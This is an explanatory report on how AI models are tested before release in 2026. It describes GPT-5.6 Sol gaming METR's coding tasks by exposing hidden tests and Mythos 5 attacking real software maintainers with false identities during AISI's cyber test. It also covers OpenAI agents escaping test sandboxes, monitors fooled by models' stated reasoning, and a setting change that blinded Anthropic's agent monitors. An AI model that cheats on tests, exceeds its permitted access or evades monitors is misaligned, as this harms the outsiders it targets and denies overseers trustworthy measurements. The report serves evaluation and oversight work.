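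Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. They had mostly switched from searching the web to looking for answers in the test environment, which models can also do in a secret test.

### How cheating ruined a measurement

METR (2026) encountered a much worse case in June while trying to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

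METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR used for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
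| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success, so these tasks are longer than its time horizon under the first rule and shorter under the second.

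Without cheating, the model might have succeeded in none, some or all of the other four attempts. Discarding them gives three successes in six, or 50%, which assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. That figure is too high if the model cheated mainly when it was stuck. In METR's evaluation, discarding the attempts that involved cheating also left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

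METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it. The test result was compatible with both 13 hours and 11,400 hours, so it provides little evidence for or against most claims about the model.

METR thinks its prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. The Cybench results suggest that clearer rules might recover much of the lost measurement, though METR would then have to rerun older models under those rules to keep its comparisons fair.

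### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness can bias a result in either direction. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use. A model that concludes a network is fake may attack computers it would otherwise leave alone, because the attack seems harmless. In a test of dangerous skills, a model might also perform poorly on purpose.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, measured both kinds of awareness for AISI. They placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a permitted target, but the model could also attack outsiders, such as volunteers who maintain free software. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

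| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but their output also mentioned much more often that the exercise might be a test of their conduct. Mythos 5's output mentioned this in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is real.

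The possible error is large. Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and never attacks an outsider in those, and attacks in a share *r* of the others. The evaluator will observe an attack rate of

(1 − *a*)*r*.

An observed attack rate of 1% could come from a model that never recognises the test and attacks in 1% of runs, or from one that recognises the test in 90% of runs and attacks in 10% of the rest. The second model would attack ten times as often as the first when it did not suspect a test.

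Mythos 5's result needs much less correction. It attacked in 60% of runs, and if it recognised the test in 2% of runs and held back in those, its attack rate in the others was about 61%. When researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of conduct 45% of the time. It can't have recognised the test that often while working and held back each time, because the two rates add up to more than 100%. Either the question itself prompted some of those answers, or Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite suspecting a test.

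GPT-6 Astra's rate of 32% is more likely to overstate than understate what it would do on the real internet, because the model was usually right that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of some experiments for this reason. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says that nothing is real, because Mythos 5 had said the same about real people.

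The risk that models will recognise a test gives evaluators another reason to withhold details of their test environments. If the names of a range's machines or the wording of its prompts get into training data, a model may learn to recognise the range without seeing a solution. AISI removes a range's codename from the transcript excerpts it publishes.

Keeping a test secret does not help if the model can tell that it is in a simulation. In AISI's 100 exercises, another language model, Opus 5, ran the simulation, and a model can notice inconsistencies even in an environment it has never seen before. AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic.

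### The incident of July 2026

Mythos 5 attacked real people during an ordinary AISI test of hacking ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test comparing a new cyber range with one already in use. AISI ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope that were directed at real people or organisations.

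Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but said in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

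AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet so that they could download tools, so they did not have to break out of anything. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope.

These mistakes don't fully explain what happened, because some agents acted the same way when they had all the instructions they needed. The behavior also depended on the model. When Anthropic replayed the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

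In AISI's own simulated replays, Järviniemi and colleagues edited the notes from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet when they gave it the same edited notes and asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person.

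The researchers describe this as motivated reasoning, because Mythos 5's bad arguments always supported carrying on. For example, it often took a file written for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such files. The researchers know too little about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 to say what in its training caused this.

In the incident, one agent left accounts and instructions online that agents in later runs found and used. This is also a statistical problem, because formulas for the uncertainty of a success rate usually assume that runs are independent. If agents can help one another, ten runs may provide much less information than ten independent runs would.

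AISI discovered the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. It had no system for watching the agents as they worked, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

### Similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers had similar failures in their own testing, some of them worse. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face during cyber evaluations were not allowed to use the internet. According to OpenAI, they communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to get online. The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the hacking went unnoticed for two months.

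OpenAI disclosed a second case the day AISI published its report. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular, the private evaluator, had mistakenly given OpenAI's models internet access, and that they broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company in the exercise. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* reported OpenAI's explanation that its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had believed the site was part of the simulation.

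Anthropic found four incidents, all in tests built by one outside partner. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* identifies the partner in the first three as Irregular. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, so this test did more damage than AISI's.

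In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later decided it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had seen strong evidence that the internet was real and had explained it away. The revised account is more credible than the first because it is less favourable to Anthropic's product.

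Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen caught them reliably. But a monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it concluded from that reasoning that nothing was real. METR had a similar problem when it used AI to analyse the Hugging Face transcripts, and its chief scientist called that analysis "very credulous". AISI's cheating monitor also reads the model's reasoning, so it might miss cheating when the model gives a plausible excuse.

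By May 2026, METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Faults that only the owner can find

The wrongly configured prompts belonged to tasks that nobody outside AISI could inspect. One task in the tests behind AISI's cheating study had a similar fault, as it was impossible to solve. The model taking it eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and this set off a security alert. AISI reported no damage or leak. If the task had been public, other people might have found that it had no solution.

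Private companies' hidden tests have the same weakness. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company did not identify it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some from tests that it did not realise had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident of similar severity.

Impossible tasks lower the scores of honest models and can place a cheating model above a stronger, honest one. If five tasks in a set of 95 are impossible, an honest model that solves 70% of the other 90 will score about 66% overall. A slightly weaker model that solves only 68% of those 90, but passes the five impossible tasks by cheating, will score about 70%.

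Evaluators can also use an impossible task to detect cheating, since any model that passes it must have broken the rules. Anthropic has added a hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Keeping such a task secret makes cheating easier to detect, because the task works best if models cannot recognise it.

AISI says it is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. It is also building monitors that can flag or block an action during a test. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic. Restricting access should prevent the most dangerous behaviour, but it also makes it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested.

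### Disclosure and outside review

AISI published a 35-page technical report on 4 August, a week after it discovered the incident. Obsolete called the report admirably thorough and compared it favourably with OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack. It also asked why AISI was still running agents with internet access, without better monitoring, days after OpenAI disclosed that attack.

The report shows that an evaluator can be open about its failures without publishing its tasks. AISI gave the number of runs for the two models involved, described its own mistakes and published parts of Mythos 5's reasoning. Readers could check part of this account because some of the agents' activity was public and GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the activity had broken its rules.

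AISI still has an interest in readers blaming the model rather than its test, and Anthropic has the opposite interest. Their October analyses carry more weight because both found serious problems in Mythos 5's behaviour. But the two organisations shared and discussed their findings as they worked, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

AISI also searched its older tests for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time of the report, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The search is a useful check on AISI's claim that its published scores are clean, but AISI was again checking its own work.

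AISI announced in August that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, though they had not settled its scope. On 23 October, AISI said it was sharing the transcripts and access with METR. METR appears not to have published any conclusions by early December 2026.

The review's value will depend heavily on its terms. Two METR staff and a contractor from the non-profit Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face attack for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Indian Express reported that OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to one week of the two-month episode and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Their 91-page report still revealed how the agents had coordinated their plans and tried to hide them. Anthropic's broader agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend,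 and covers staff interviews and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. AISI can't provide Anthropic's training data, so a review arranged through AISI alone is unlikely to establish why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. But AISI could let METR inspect the hidden tasks, check that each has a permitted solution and reread a sample of the transcripts behind AISI's published scores. A review limited to the 122 runs would leave AISI's other scores unchecked. METR already works with AISI and may want to keep doing so, which makes it less detached than a complete outsider.

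## What access labs give outside evaluators

METR can review AISI only to the extent that AISI and Anthropic allow, and AISI depends on developers in the same way when it tests closed models. Evaluators could test DeepSeek V4 without its maker's consent, but they need the developer's permission to test a closed model before release. The developer also largely decides which version to provide, for how long, and what else to reveal.

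### The joint test of o1

OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In December 2024, AISI and the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published a report on their joint test of o1, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. They tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. The report, *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024), describes their method and mentions "a limited period of access", but does not state how many days they had.

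The institutes tested o1's skills in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, each using its own tasks. Staff tried the model on a set of practice tasks, looked for signs that something was limiting its performance, and adjusted their prompts and tools. They then ran all the tasks, made more corrections and ran everything again.

On Cybench, o1 solved 45% of the 40 tasks at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best older model. The difference is only four tasks, and each percentage has a standard error of about 8 points. AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At its "technical non-expert" level, o1 solved 79% of the challenges and the best older model solved 90%. At the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, both solved 46%.

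It would be odd if o1 were really worse than an older model at the simpler tasks. The early version also made mistakes when it called tools and formatted its output, and such small mistakes add up over a long task. Suppose a model has the skill to solve 60% of tasks, each task takes 30 commands, and each command has a 2% chance of an error that ends the attempt. The model will get through all 30 commands only 55% of the time (0.98^30), so it will score about 33%. At an error rate of 0.2%, the same model would score about 57%.

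The institutes gave their agents simple ways to recover from such errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. They expected real users to find techniques they had missed, and thought a longer test with more resources would give clearer conclusions. They also said nobody should treat the results as a judgement on whether o1 was safe to release.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency read the American institute's transcripts and gave their views on how realistic the tasks were, an advantage few private evaluators could match.

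### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST does not name the earlier partners, but they presumably include OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both given CAISI access to their models and safeguards.

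By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements let experts from other agencies take part and allow testing in classified environments. There, officials could use tasks based on secret intelligence that they would not want to send to a company's ordinary servers.

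CAISI's access therefore seems broader than its predecessor's was in 2024. But NIST did not say how long CAISI has access to each model or whether it can inspect the model's internals. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how thorough the 40 evaluations were.

### What each kind of access can show

Access matters most when a model fails a task, because the evaluator then has to work out whether the model lacks the skill or failed for another reason.

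*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three aspects of access: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator has. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs. White-box access also allows the evaluator to inspect and modify the model's internals, and grey-box access allows some of this.

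Testing the public version shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, but a refusal reveals little about what the model is able to do. Testing a version without safeguards, such as the helpful-only models that AISI requests, shows what an attacker might achieve after getting past the safeguards.

A model's written reasoning helps an evaluator distinguish a refusal or a misunderstanding from a lack of skill, but evaluators do not always get to see it. When AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, it had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). If GPT-5 behaved well, AISI had less evidence of why.

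With fine-tuning access, an evaluator can train the model further on chosen examples, which may bring out abilities that prompting does not. This is especially useful if customers will be able to fine-tune the model too.

Another form of grey-box access lets evaluators see the probability a language model assigns to every possible next token, which can save a lot of testing. They can multiply the probabilities of the tokens in a particular answer to get the chance that the model will give it. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who can only sample has a 37% chance of never seeing it in 1,000 attempts, and needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An evaluator with the probabilities needs only a single pass through the model to calculate that rate. The method works only if the evaluator knows what wording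 to look for, so it is little help with a hacking task that a model could complete in thousands of ways.

White-box access may reveal abilities or habits that never appear in a model's outputs. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* argues that outside evaluators need such access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless. Apollo is itself an evaluator and would benefit from deeper access, but AISI's trouble interpreting the good behaviour of Anthropic's newer models supports the paper's argument. There is less evidence that white-box methods would solve the problem. Researchers have used them on open-weight models to find harmful behaviour that ordinary queries missed, but Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

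The developer's own results help an evaluator notice a suspiciously low score. In one case, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This offered some reassurance, but METR could not check the claim. Full transcripts would let an evaluator see whether the developer had tested the model properly.

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

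| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, versions without safeguards | Topics excluded from training, system prompt, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, control over sampling | Detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
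| AL3 | Full access to internals | Full internal reports and transcripts, breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days |

AISI and Apollo had at most a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, no more than about a quarter of the time required for even the lowest level of access. In a week, an evaluator can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or find out why the model failed.

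Several small gaps in access can together hide a dangerous ability. Suppose a model has the ability, but a test will reveal it only if refusals do not interfere, the prompts and tools suit the model, and staff have time to fix any faults. If the conditions are independent and each has an 80% chance of being met, the test will miss the ability 49% of the time. If better access raised each chance to 95%, the test would miss it 14% of the time. More time can also correct false positives, because evaluators can rerun a surprising success to check that it was genuine.

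### Why developers limit access

Developers worry most about theft. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and someone with enough access to its internals might reconstruct parts of the model. A version without safeguards is also dangerous if an attacker obtains it. OpenAI has stressed that its models were running with reduced safeguards when they reached the open internet during outside tests, including AISI's.

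Evaluators are attractive targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

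Charnock and colleagues reply that evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the model on the developer's servers, or work at the developer's offices. Developers can also log what evaluators do, close their accounts automatically and require confidentiality. Cryptographic methods may eventually reduce the risk of theft further. These measures make it hard to justify refusing all deeper access because of that risk. They are less convincing for complete access to a model's internals, which developers had not yet tried giving to outsiders.

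Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an evaluator who learns how one company trains its models may later work with a competitor. Developers can restrict such information to the few people who need it, but those people will still know it if they move on to other work.

Outside tests also take up staff time and may delay a release. The staff time needed should fall with practice, since a company can appoint one person to deal with evaluators and use standard contracts. The delay is mostly a commercial choice, since the company sets the release date. Developers have a better technical objection to long tests, which is that a model may change a good deal in the last 20 business days before release. An evaluator who starts early may therefore test a version that differs from the final one.

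### The cost of depending on consent

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant access to private information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can influence when a test takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. They can also decline the next test, as Anthropic did when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing.

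METR conducted its reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report under differing terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could remove any part of their review or block its publication, but it did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

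A company's power to block publication makes published reviews harder to interpret, even if the company never uses it. If a company allowed seven favourable reviews and blocked three unfavourable ones, the public would see only favourable reviews. Readers can correct for this only if evaluators are free to say that the company blocked a review.

METR had better terms for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and could redact private information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether they mattered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold.

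The private data seems to have made a difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He notes that the acceleration is much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Some members of METR's team had expected a smaller effect.

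Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so readers of the review have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 several companies promised much deeper access. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators see roughly what employees doing similar work see, usually from inside the company's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the risks now come from how companies use AI internally, which an evaluator cannot observe by sending queries to a model.

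A METR pilot at Anthropic in March 2026 supports this argument. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Changing one software setting made the company's systems misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. METR thought someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have been very unlikely to notice the flaw.

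METR and Redwood Research had less access that summer, when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not query the model involved.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Under their proposal, a company would give evaluators any information they request unless it states a specific reason for refusing. It could redact sensitive details, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Serious disputes would go to the company's board.

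Companies object that evaluators working in their offices may overhear trade secrets or discover something that exposes the company to a lawsuit. A waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor would help protect the secrets, and might even make evaluators less of a risk than employees who can change companies immediately. The legal risk is harder to remove, and under a voluntary system only the companies that cooperate bear it.

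Better access gives evaluators more evidence, but they still have to decide what would count as safe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make standard safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR, which stands to gain from the arrangement she is questioning.

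Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators whether or not its competitors followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access", and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and refuse any payment that depended on their findings.

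### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' posts about their dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

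OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not explain what else they had done, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

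The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can use a genuine confidentiality breach, even one made during legitimate safety work, as an excuse to remove a critic. The researchers describe specifically what OpenAI told them, but OpenAI may have information it cannot publish.

The dismissals could affect outside evaluation even if OpenAI was justified. Evaluators rely on employees to explain how systems work and point out what the evaluators have missed, and employees who are unsure of the rules may say less. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said they feared this effect, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. They urged the company to keep its promise to embed evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, adds that they asked for clear rules on how staff may work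 with outside organisations, and that OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

### What the companies delivered

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The published terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
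|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Tools and systems similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Employees | Anthropic encourages them to share information | OpenAI approves them in advance | OpenAI approves them in advance |
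| Publication | Without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions | Two reports, subject to redactions | Subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the September promises. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the permitted redactions include customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model design. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, and organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

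OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce, the evaluator, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious restriction because internal models took part in the Hugging Face attack. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so they will at least reach people with authority over the company.

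According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule may prevent mistakes based on office gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from its own staff.

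Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators also lack access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangements, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) rejects the description "independent". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism. The terms do not show that the evaluators' findings will be wrong, and Apollo and Transluce have secured the right to explain what they could not assess.

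### What laws and agreements require

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the most specific about access. Companies that sign it must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It defines appropriate time as at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but is vague about access and information. In their January taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues argue that AL1 is the minimum the code allows for frontier models, though they accept that others may read it differently. On their reading, companies should give evaluators a version of the model with few safeguards and let them see its reasoning, but need not give them access to its internals.

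American companies made a looser promise in September, when they agreed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, but the pilots give less access than Altman had offered. Anthropic also cites the accord for an arrangement that gives METR much more access.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to outside assessment and to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the September proposal by Charnock and colleagues. The auditor's job is to check whether the developer has complied with the law, not to test what a model can do. California's SB 53 requires developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries could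 inform officials about models the public has never seen, but the developers write the summaries themselves.

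## Testing without revealing the test or the model

An evaluator with a secret test does not want the developer to see its tasks, and the developer of a closed model does not want the evaluator to have its weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model. But the model can attempt a task only if the task and the weights are on the same machine, and whoever runs an ordinary computer can read everything on it.

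An evaluator can download the weights of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 and run the test in private. Testing a closed model nearly always means risking that the developer will see the test. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no outside evaluator that had received a frontier model's weights in order to protect a benchmark.

### Sending prompts to the developer

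Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the developer's service, but the developer's computers have to decrypt it before the model can process it. In an agent test, the service also receives the output of every command. After a long run on a cyber range, the developer's logs could contain a map of the network, the passwords the agent found and, if the agent succeeded, a working route through the whole range.

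Developers can promise not to keep test prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) sets out the usual terms. The company does not keep prompts or responses after processing a request, its staff cannot review them, and it does not train on business customers' data unless they agree. OpenAI has offered outside testers the same protection "where needed".

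If the developer keeps the promise, there is no log for an engineer to add to a training set by mistake or for a thief to steal. But the evaluator can't check, because a service that secretly kept a copy of the prompt would return the same answer as one that deleted it. A misconfigured system could also save prompts accidentally, and the risk grows each time the evaluator reuses the tasks. If testing each model carries a 2% chance of a leak, an evaluator that runs the same tasks on 30 models has a 45% chance of at least one leak.

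ARC Prize, the foundation whose puzzles CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4, requires zero data retention from every company it tests but still expects that some tasks may leak over time. It therefore calls these puzzles "semi-private", and it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

Developers cannot always offer zero retention when government testers most need it. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), one AI company replied that zero retention was available on request but not always possible for new models before release. Companies also have a safety reason to keep logs, since some misuse is visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, and that OpenAI was testing a system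 that would alert it to misuse without showing it the prompts. Government testers may have separate terms, but a test of a model's hacking skill looks much like the misuse that companies use these logs to detect.

### Testing on NIST's computers

The evaluator and the developer can also give their secrets, the test and the model, to a third party. NIST launched a programme of this kind, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that a part of NIST other than CAISI runs it and that participation is voluntary.

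NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two groups of participants. Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain and a task to perform on it, while model providers submit models. NIST runs the models on the data in its own closed test environment and scores them all in the same way. Data providers learn how well leading models handle their problem. Model providers learn how their models compare with others but do not receive the data. NIST publishes the scores on a leaderboard that names each model.

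The programme started with the three tests in NIST's *AITE Overview*. The first scores in NIST's *AITE Test Results* came from one example model, an open-source system from autumn 2025. Lower scores are better on all three tests.

| Field | What the model has to do | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny devices that trap single electrons | Judge whether an image of electrical measurements shows two dots, one or none | 641 | Mean squared error of 0.27 (0.24–0.30) |
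| Human genome | Judge from an image whether a set of genetic variants is correct | 10,000 | Average error rate of 0.56 (0.55–0.57) |
| Public safety | Judge whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | Detection cost of 0.07 (0.03–0.10) |

The genome score combines the rates at which a model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects variants. If it is the plain average of the two rates, as its name suggests, flipping a coin would score 0.5, and the example model did slightly worse. None of the three tests measures a dangerous capability. NIST's *FAQs* also warn against expecting similar results on new data or tasks.

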